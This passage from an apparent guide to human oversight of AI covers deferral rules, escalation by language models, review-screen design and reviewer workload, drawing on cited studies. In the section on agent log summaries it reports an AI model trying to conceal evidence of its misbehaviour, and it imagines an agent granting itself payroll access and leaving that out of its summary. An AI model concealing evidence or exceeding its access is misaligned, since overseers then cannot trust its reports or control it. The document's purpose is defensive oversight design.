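If harm would happen before a reviewer could act, the organisation can sometimes slow the system down. For example, a bank can hold large transfers for an hour, and an email system can delay sending by a minute. The organisation can also make actions reversible, for example by keeping the old version of each record, or limit how much the system can do before someone reviews its work, for example to 50 changes per batch.

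When people can't oversee a system in real time, they have to make their decisions in advance. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails set before deployment. This resembles the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux describe for emergency braking. A person decides which actions the system may never take and what triggers an automatic stop, tests these rules on past cases, and revises them after reviewing what happened. Because this person reviews the rules, the specification shouldn't list them as a check on individual decisions.

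An automatic stop also requires a safe state to stop in. An agent that edits accounts can just stop editing, but an insulin pump has to fall back to a preset dose because the patient still needs insulin. A system shouldn't be allowed to take an action that could cause severe, irreversible harm if a person can't review it in time and no limit or fallback would contain the harm.

### When to defer a case

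*Deferral* is a rule that passes some cases from the AI to a person. A case x is worth passing on if the expected cost of the AI's errors exceeds the expected cost of the person's errors plus the cost of the review:

E[cost of AI error | x] > E[cost of person's error | x] + c

If every error costs the same amount C, this simplifies to

p_person(x) − p_AI(x) > c / C

where p is the probability of being right on that case. Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. The person then has to be more than 5 percentage points likelier to be right. If the AI is 90% likely to be right about a case, a reviewer who would be right 93% of the time is more accurate but not worth consulting. If an error costs $1,000, a lead of just over half a point is enough.

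Some errors are often more harmful than others, and the first formula accounts for that. A missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm, so a scan that a detector rates 95% likely to be clean may deserve a review even when one it rates 95% likely to show a bleed does not.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea to Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a system's accuracy and how often it declines to answer. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty of c, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. In *selective classification*, a form of selective prediction, the designer instead limits the share of cases on which the system may decline. This suits a team with a fixed number of reviewer hours, which can, for example, send reviewers the 5% of cases where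 the system is least confident.

Neither method accounts for who reviews the case. Reviewers also make mistakes, more often on some cases than on others. If an error costs four times as much as a review and the reviewer is always right, the AI should pass on every case on which it is less than 75% confident. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%. A threshold set for a perfect reviewer would therefore send this reviewer cases between 65% and 75% confidence, which would cost less on average if the AI decided them.

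### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, a program learns from past decisions where the person does better. Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together, a classifier h, which answers, and a rejector r, which decides who answers. They try to minimise the cost of the whole system:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1(r(x) = 0) + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here y is the correct answer and m is the person's answer. The first term is the loss from the classifier's answer when it keeps the case (r = 0), and the second is the loss from deferring (r = 1), which can include a penalty for the reviewer's time. If there is no such penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer.

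Computers can't minimise this cost directly in most realistic settings, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer that the classifier can give. For a problem with ten classes, the system distributes its probability over eleven options, and training minimises

−log p(y) − 1(m = y) · log p(defer)

The first part rewards probability placed on the correct answer for every training case, and the second rewards probability placed on "defer" only for cases that the person got right.

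Training the classifier and the deferral rule together allows the classifier to specialise. Suppose a simple model can't fit two groups of patients at once, and doctors already diagnose the first group perfectly. A model trained on all the patients does badly on both groups. With joint training, the deferral rule can send the first group to the doctors, so the model only has to fit the second. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then comparing their confidence.

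The advantage was smaller with more realistic data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person by drawing answers from CIFAR-10H, the collection of human judgements on tiny images, and this simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system deferred 48% of the images to the person and reached 96.3% accuracy overall. The confidence comparison deferred 21% and reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone. The study demonstrates the method but doesn't show how real reviewers would perform, because most of its experts were simulated in even simpler ways.

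A deferral rule can also make a system less fair. In an experiment by Mozannar and Sontag on detecting hateful and offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of about 23 percentage points. The simulated expert's gap was 3 points. When a rule chose between the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to about 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce it. An organisation can't infer the fairness of the combined system from separate tests of the AI and the reviewers, so it has to measure wrongful flags for each group after applying the rule.

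Later research has mostly refined the training method. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explains that the 2020 method finds the best rule if the model is flexible enough, but that a simpler model can miss a perfect division of labour even when one exists. It is one of several papers that look for training methods without this weakness. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers deferral to several experts, who may be people or other models. It also covers a two-stage version, in which the AI is already trained and only the deferral rule must be learned. A hospital that buys a finished product needs the two-stage version because it usually can't retrain the product.

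### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides when a medical-imaging AI should defer to a clinician, without changing the AI itself. For each of a set of past cases, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, confirmed by a biopsy or laboratory test. It uses these to estimate the ranges of scores in which deferring would improve a weighted sum of *sensitivity* (the share of diseased patients the system catches) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it clears), and it defers cases whose scores fall in those ranges.

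A hospital could instead try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that did best on past cases. But with few confirmed cancers, many pairs do equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. CoDoC avoids this by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores. The two approaches performed almost identically with large sets of past cases, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000.

The best-known result comes from breast screening in the UK, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. On records from 25,856 women, this process caught 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of healthy women. When CoDoC let the AI decide some cases and sent the others through the usual process, 68.3% of cancers were caught and 96.9% of healthy women were cleared. The number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives,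 although these rates imply a reduction of about 20%.

They also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. With three of them, it raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, while requiring one radiologist reading for every 2.9 to 3.8 patients. It didn't improve the other two, which were the most accurate. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the deferral rule on the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on the AI alone, so no rule based on the same score and trained without the test cases could have helped much. Any team can run this check before building a deferral system.

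All these results come from old records. The radiologists had read an ordinary mix of cases, without knowing that a program would later select some of their readings. If they received only the cases that CoDoC defers, they would see a different mix and might read them differently. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop the system, describes the medical settings as hypothetical, and Dvijotham and colleagues call for studies in real use. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later system for staging liver disease reduced the need for radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI at recognising early scarring, which gave a rule a clear basis for dividing the work.

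### Errors made with high confidence

A rule that sends a case to a person only when the AI's confidence is low can't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases. It is confident about 900 of them and right on 97% of those, which leaves 27 errors. It is unsure about the other 100 and gets 30 wrong. If reviewers receive only the 100 uncertain cases and judge every one correctly, they correct 30 of the 57 errors and never see the other 27.

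The AI in this example may be perfectly calibrated, since a calibrated AI that is 97% confident is wrong 3% of the time. The rule may also make the best use of reviewers' time, because they find an error in about every third uncertain case but would have to read about 33 confident cases to find one. The rule becomes dangerous if the confident errors are the most harmful ones, or if conditions change. For example, a bleed detector connected to an unfamiliar scanner may label scans clean with high confidence because it fails to detect bleeds in the new images. The confidence rules that Shi and colleagues tried also missed many of the errors that people working with the AI could have corrected.

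One remedy is to send some cases to a person however confident the system is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions apply even when the agent is confident. The irreversibility condition works best if people list the irreversible actions beforehand and software enforces the list, because an agent that is wrong about the task may also be wrong about whether it can undo the result.

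Other signals can come from outside the AI, such as a patient's symptoms that don't fit a clean scan. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the confident cases. They will find few errors this way, but they can estimate how many the rule misses and whether that number is rising.

### Letting a model decide when to ask

Designers often let a language model decide when to involve a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight models do this. The tasks included predicting whether a lender would approve a loan and whether raters would call a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, usually after learning how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

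Given the same information, the models escalated at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither model size nor family predicted this threshold. Replacing one model with another could therefore sharply raise or lower the number of escalations, even if both models are equally accurate.

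DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the accuracy information. The estimates were too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

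Telling GPT-5-mini that an error costs four times as much as an escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to calculate expected costs decided correctly almost every time, even on a kind of task absent from its training, but it was given the accuracy for each case. Without that figure, it made one up and was right about 84% of the time. An organisation that trains a model to apply the deferral formula therefore still has to measure the accuracy that goes into it. The study also counted the human answer as correct by definition, so its thresholds are too high for reviewers who make mistakes.

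Agents that act through tools pose a further problem, because models differ widely in how much the stakes affect whether they act. Pochampally gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. Higher stakes changed the rate by 0 to 65 points. The stakes had no effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed most often with the human annotators.

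Those models were judging an action that somebody else had proposed. When they had to carry out the tasks themselves, all ten asked less often, and one went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. A questionnaire about what an agent would do is therefore poor evidence of how often it will consult a reviewer. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by 52.5 percentage points.

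The scenarios don't give reliable error rates. The three annotators, all computer science students, often disagreed about whether the agent should act, and 13 of the 24 pairs meant to differ only in stakes or reversibility also differed in something else. The gap between judging and acting is more reliable because it compares each model with itself. Pochampally also found that three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly. An organisation should therefore write down which actions need permission and have the software hold those actions until somebody approves them, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent asking. Each request should cover one action, because a plain "yes" settled 97.5% of simple permission requests but far fewer of those that also asked other questions.

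An agent can also decide to hand over partway through a task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), an agent keeps estimating its chance of success as it reasons, and hands over once the expected loss from continuing is greater than the expected loss from handing over. The agent hands over to a stronger model, but the same calculation could apply to a person. The evidence comes mainly from simulations.

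*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose among such rules. A team sets a reliability target, tries different rules on one set of cases, and picks the one that meets the target with the least human review. It then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. In audits of patient records, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 29.6%, a difference of nearly 100 reviews per 1,000 cases that comparing accuracy alone would have missed. Presumably, Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors.

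A team can test rules for reviewing finished work by replaying saved runs. Chatrath and colleagues point out that if a person can step in during the task, the agent's later steps depend on what that person did, so the team has to run or simulate the whole process again.

### A worked example: 10,000 account changes

In an example with invented figures, an agent proposes 10,000 account changes a day, of which 100 are harmful. An automatic monitor flags 500 changes, and 80 of those are harmful. Reviewers need three minutes per change. When they review only the flagged changes, they catch 85% of the harmful ones and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. If they reviewed all 10,000, only 1% of the changes they saw would be harmful. We assume this rarity would make them less ready to object, so they would catch 60% of the harmful changes and wrongly block 0.75% of the harmless ones.

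| Policy | Harmful changes stopped | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes blocked | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | none |
| Block every flagged change | 80 | 20 | 420 | none |
| Review the flagged changes | 68 | 32 | 21 | 25 hours |
| Review all changes | 60 | 40 | about 74 | 500 hours |

In every column, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing only the flagged changes. This depends only partly on the assumption about rarity. If reviewers still stopped 85% of harmful changes and wrongly blocked 5% of harmless ones when reviewing all 10,000, they would stop 17 more harmful changes than by reviewing only the flagged ones, but would wrongly block 474 more harmless ones and work another 475 hours.

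The choice between reviewing the flagged changes and blocking them automatically is closer. Review misses 12 more harmful changes (80 − 68) and avoids 399 wrong blocks (420 − 21). If a missed harm costs M and a wrong block costs B, review is better when

12M < 399B, or M < 33.25B

So review is better than automatic blocking only if a missed harm is less than about 33 times as bad as a wrong block, before counting the reviewers' time. If a wrong block annoys a customer and a missed harm lets a thief empty an account, the bank should probably block every flagged change and let customers appeal.

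Including the reviewers' pay narrows the range further. Suppose a wrong block costs $10 and an hour of review costs $40, so the 25 hours cost $1,000. Review is then the cheapest of the four policies only if a missed harm costs between about $18 and about $249. Allowing everything is cheaper than review below that range, and automatic blocking is cheaper above it.

The bank can do better by treating the flagged changes differently according to how likely each is to be harmful. Suppose a missed harm costs $200, and reviewers are equally good at judging every kind of flagged change. For a change with probability q of being harmful, the expected costs are:

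- allow: 200q
- block: 10(1 − q)
- review: 0.15 × 200q + 0.05 × 10(1 − q) + 2

The last term is the cost of three minutes' work. Review is the cheapest option when q is between about 1.5% and 19%. The bank should automatically allow the change below that range and automatically block it above.

The bank still has to time each review according to the harm the change could do. Twenty-five hours of review is more than three working days for one person, so some changes will wait for review. The bank can hold a flagged change of password or payee until somebody has looked at it, but let a flagged change of marketing preferences take effect at once, because a reviewer can reverse it the next day.

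Of these policies, only reviewing everything can stop any of the 20 harmful changes that the monitor didn't flag. Reviewing a random sample of 200 unflagged changes a day would take ten hours a day. Over 30 days the sample would contain about 13 harmful changes, and reviewers who catch 60% would recognise about eight. That is too few to protect customers, but the bank could use them to estimate roughly how much the monitor is missing and to see what kind of change it misses.

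## Designing what the reviewer sees

The design of the review screen affects whether reviewers notice an error and what they can do about it. The screen can show or hide the AI's answer, its reasons, its confidence and the evidence it used. Researchers have tested most of these choices, and several aids that people like make them worse at catching the AI's errors.

### Why some aids help and others mislead

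An aid helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes wrong answers look more doubtful than right ones. Suppose a bleed detector is wrong on 10% of scans and writes a short report on each. If 25% of its wrong reports contradict themselves but only 2% of its right ones do, a contradiction is a useful cue. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a report is wrong once the radiologist has noticed the cue:

odds after = odds before × P(cue | wrong) / P(cue | right)

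Before the radiologist sees any cue, the odds that a report is wrong are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. A contradiction in the report multiplies those odds by 12.5, which raises the chance to 58%. If the detector's explanations are equally fluent for right and wrong answers, a fluent explanation multiplies the odds by 1, so the chance of an error stays at 10%. If the explanation still makes the report more convincing, the radiologist will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

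Accepting more of everything can raise average accuracy, because most of the AI's answers are right. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, then:

change in accuracy = p × (change where the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (change where the AI is wrong)

Suppose the AI is right on 95% of cases. An aid that makes reviewers 3 percentage points more accurate on those cases and 30 points less accurate on the rest still raises their average accuracy by more than a point. The loss is easier to overlook when the AI is more accurate, because the cases it gets wrong make up less of the average.

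### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect reviewers' judgement is to make them think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Techniques that do this are called *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

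Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it, while others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two.

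| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

Showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately raised average accuracy by 14 points. But on the meals the AI got wrong, accuracy fell by 41 points, a loss that can't be seen in the average. Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of that loss without reducing average accuracy. Participants still followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw it immediately.

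The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a forced wait. Answering first does record the reviewer's judgement before they see the advice, which is useful for measuring reliance later.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the measures that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating, and that too much disruption can make people perform worse. In the meal experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not like them significantly less. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong. An organisation that relies on a satisfaction survey could therefore choose a design that helps reviewers catch fewer errors.

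Answering first suits short cases that a reviewer can judge alone, such as a single scan. A reviewer can't redo a day of an AI agent's work before checking it. They could instead write down beforehand which accounts they expect the agent to change and what would make them reject the work, though we can't infer from the meal experiment how well this would work.

### Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

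The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues tested whether reviewers should see the AI's verdict. It used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Trained raters had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

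Because the output had separate parts, Jain and colleagues could show different parts to different people. One group worked without help, and nine groups each saw a different version of the output. The least informative version contained only search results, and the fullest added quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Another version, called a debate, showed two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people on average. The main comparison uses the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, since a deferral rule would send those to people:

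| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did about 16 points worse than without help.

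A likely reason is that a quotation can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer who sees only the quotation may reach the right conclusion, but one who has also seen the AI's verdict has less reason to read the quotation carefully.

Showing people the AI's overall verdict alone did not cause a significant loss, but showing it with the AI's confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, did. Neither search results without quotations nor the debate made a significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. The debate contained twice as much text as any other version, so many people may have ignored it.

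Warnings and bonuses also failed to prevent automation bias. People saw warnings in several places on the screens that the AI's information could be misleading, but they still relied on it too much. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered people a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people without help.

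Accuracy on the full set reached 91.3% when people shown the quotations decided the 280 sentences by majority vote and the AI decided the rest, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the assisted round was open to people who had taken part earlier. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined system scored 90.3% when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw the quotations. Showing these raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organisation should therefore retest its interface as its reviewers gain experience.

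Reviewers sometimes can't avoid seeing the verdict they are checking. A reviewer who approves an agent's payment has to see the payment, but the screen can show the invoice and the supplier's record and leave out the agent's argument for paying. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases also knows what the monitor concluded. Mixing in some unflagged cases would hide this, but reviewing them would take extra time.

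### Explanations

Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when the AI's advice came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so the AI alone would have done better than people and the AI together. So they chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

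Every participant with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw only the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task, even when one of the researchers wrote them.

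On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less there because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

This suggests that explanations are least risky when reviewers can check them against the case. For example, a radiologist can look at the part of a scan that a detector has marked, but cannot use the scan to check a paragraph about why the detector is usually reliable.

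Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a researcher found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence, but they were no more accurate.

### Confidence displays

A confidence score can warn of errors only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The models Shi and colleagues tested were often confidently wrong. Raw scores can also be badly calibrated, as Bansal and colleagues found with their language models. They corrected the scores on separate data before displaying them.

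The experiments give little reason to expect much from showing reviewers the AI's confidence. On all three of Bansal's tasks, participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than both people alone and the AI alone. But no one saw the recommendation without the confidence, so we can't tell whether the confidence contributed. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong, even though its confidence was low on all 280 sentences.

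An organisation can instead use the confidence score to change what the reviewer sees. For instance, when confidence is below a set level, the interface could hide the AI's verdict and show only the evidence until the reviewer has answered.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately and together. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, with two possible answers each, after reading a reply from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The replies came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. The table shows how often participants were right:

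| Reply contained | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised the average by 3 points but made people less accurate when Theta was wrong. Sources made people more accurate whether Theta was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong, perhaps because people felt less need to check. Scores in the "AI wrong" column are low partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the differences between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

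Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may simply have been more careful. Some participants said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led mostly to accurate pages, but links to irrelevant pages could make an answer seem just as credible without exposing its errors.

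It is probably better to show the relevant passage next to the claim it supports. Jain and colleagues did this and had software check that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. The check prevents the AI from inventing a quotation, but the AI can still choose a misleading one.

Contradictions were another useful sign of error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only three questions and the contradictions arose by chance. It still suggests that software that highlights conflicting figures could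 help reviewers. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often such highlights would make people reject a right answer.

### Alternatives

In studies by Shi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, showing several possible answers, which might encourage people to compare them, helped mainly when the AI's suggestion was right. Bansal and colleagues added an argument for the second most likely answer only when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. This may be because the AI was still right in most of those cases. In each set of reviews, it correctly judged 18 of the 25 it was less confident about, so people who became equally sceptical of all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

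Showing reviewers alternatives is more likely to help if the screen also shows evidence that distinguishes them. For example, two possible diagnoses are easier to compare when the reviewer can also see a laboratory result that fits only one of them.

### Summaries of long agent logs

An AI agent can produce thousands of log entries in a day, so the reviewer usually has to rely on a summary. The summary can mislead in the ways already described, because a report of success is a verdict and an account of the agent's reasons is an explanation. If the agent writes the summary itself, it may also leave out what the reviewer most needs to see. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have evidence of misbehaviour concealed, so the omission may be deliberate.

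Even an accurate summary can hide a problem by the way it divides up the work. Xu and colleagues had a model split difficult questions into parts and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 points on a set of fact-finding questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It made no difference on three sets of questions about deception, presumably because the parts covered the topic of a conversation but not whether anyone was being deceptive. Similarly, a summary such as "read the invoices, updated the records, sent the report" might not mention that the agent gave itself access to the payroll folder.

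A summary is safer if ordinary software compiles it from the records of the systems the agent used. It would list payments, data changes, new permissions and failed attempts, with irreversible actions first and a link from each line to the original entry. The agent's account can come last. These suggestions are extrapolated from experiments on much shorter tasks, so a team should test its summary by planting known bad actions in old logs. If reviewers with the summary miss actions that reviewers with the full log catch, the summary is leaving out something important.

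### Controls for intervening

A reviewer must understand enough to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do so. Gaube and colleagues list several kinds of intervention, including correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision.

Four controls cover most individual cases, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act names the same four. The examples again use an agent that maintains customer accounts at a bank:

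| Control | What the reviewer does | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Decides on an address change without using the agent's proposal | Access to the customer's original request, and no automatic use of the proposal |
| Override | Replaces the agent's address with the correct one | A way to enter a different answer, and a rule that the agent can't change it back |
| Reverse | Restores the old address after the change has taken effect | A copy of the earlier record, and a list of everything that has used the new one |
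| Safe stop | Halts the agent during a batch of changes | A defined safe state, and a way to block the agent's access without its cooperation |

Disregarding or overriding an AI's answer should take no more effort than accepting it. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often over-rely on AI because checking takes more effort than it seems worth. If approval takes one click and an override requires a written justification, the interface adds to that effort. The organisation can still collect reasons by asking for them on a random sample of both approvals and overrides.

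Reversing a change restores the record but may not undo the consequences. If the bank has already sent a new card to the wrong address, correcting the address doesn't bring the card back. The screen should therefore list what the reviewer still has to do, such as cancel the card.

A stop button that only sends the agent an instruction may fail if the agent is busy, faulty or ignores it. Withdrawing the agent's permissions in the systems it uses is safer. The stop also has to cover any other agents that the agent has started and any work it has queued. Otherwise, 200 emails may still leave the mail server after the agent has halted. If the agent is halfway through a change that affects several records, the system has to either complete the change or undo it. The bank can only find out whether all this works by pressing the button during a realistic drill.

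### Interface checks

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Reviewers form their own view first where the case allows it | Their first answers are blank, or take too little time to have required any thought |
| Showing the verdict doesn't suppress their judgement | Average accuracy rises, but reviewers correct fewer of the AI's errors |
| Explanations help to separate right answers from wrong ones | Reviewers accept more wrong answers when they see an explanation |
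| Confidence scores are informative, and reviewers use them | The AI is wrong as often at high confidence as at low, or reviewers check both equally little |
| Sources expose errors | Reviewers rarely open them, or the cited passage doesn't support the claim |
| The log summary includes the important actions | Someone who reads the full log finds a harmful action that the summary omits |
| Overrides and reversals take full effect | The AI's original answer reappears in a later record |
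| The stop control leaves the system in a safe state | During a drill, queued actions continue or records remain half changed |

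## Staffing, workload and authority of reviewers

Reviewers with a well-designed interface can still miss errors if they have too many cases, too little practice or no power to stop the system. The organisation sets these conditions when it decides who reviews, for how long, and who supports them.

Gaube and colleagues write that an organisation has to train its reviewers and set aside time for the work, as well as assign it. They also warn that a badly designed role can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

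An organisation can check with simple arithmetic whether it has set aside enough time for review. The bank that reviews 500 flagged account changes a day, at three minutes each, needs 25 hours of reviewing. If each person can review for five hours of a shift, that takes five people, before allowing for leave and sickness. If the bank employs only three, they have 1.8 minutes for each change.

Reviewers also need someone to escalate to who can respond before the harm becomes irreversible. A reviewer who suspects at 2 a.m. that an agent is leaking customer data can't wait for a committee to meet. The organisation has to keep a decision-maker on call or let the reviewer stop the agent first and explain later.

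### Rare errors are easier to miss

*Prevalence is* the share of a reviewer's cases that are harmful or wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener searches a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

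The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the normal work of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of the misses in laboratory studies happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had got used to pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave volunteers the same option with harder images that resembled luggage X-rays, and the volunteers still missed many rare targets. An undo button is still worth including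 because it is easy to add.

Becoming more reluctant to object is partly rational. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should object only when the evidence favours "harmful" over "harmless" by a ratio of at least

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. If both errors are equally costly, β is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β at 1% is back to 1, and a reviewer who has become reluctant is making a mistake. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways of getting volunteers to lower their threshold, and most failed.

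Low prevalence is another reason a reviewer becomes less useful as the AI improves. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the errors in 1,000 cases fall from 100 to 10. At the miss rates in the 2005 experiment, a reviewer would catch 84 of the 100 but only 7 of the 10. Fewer errors get through, 3 instead of 16, so the better AI is still worth having, but the organisation pays for 1,000 reviews to catch 7 errors. These rates come from searching images, and nobody knows how well they apply to reading an agent's log.

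### Attention over a watch

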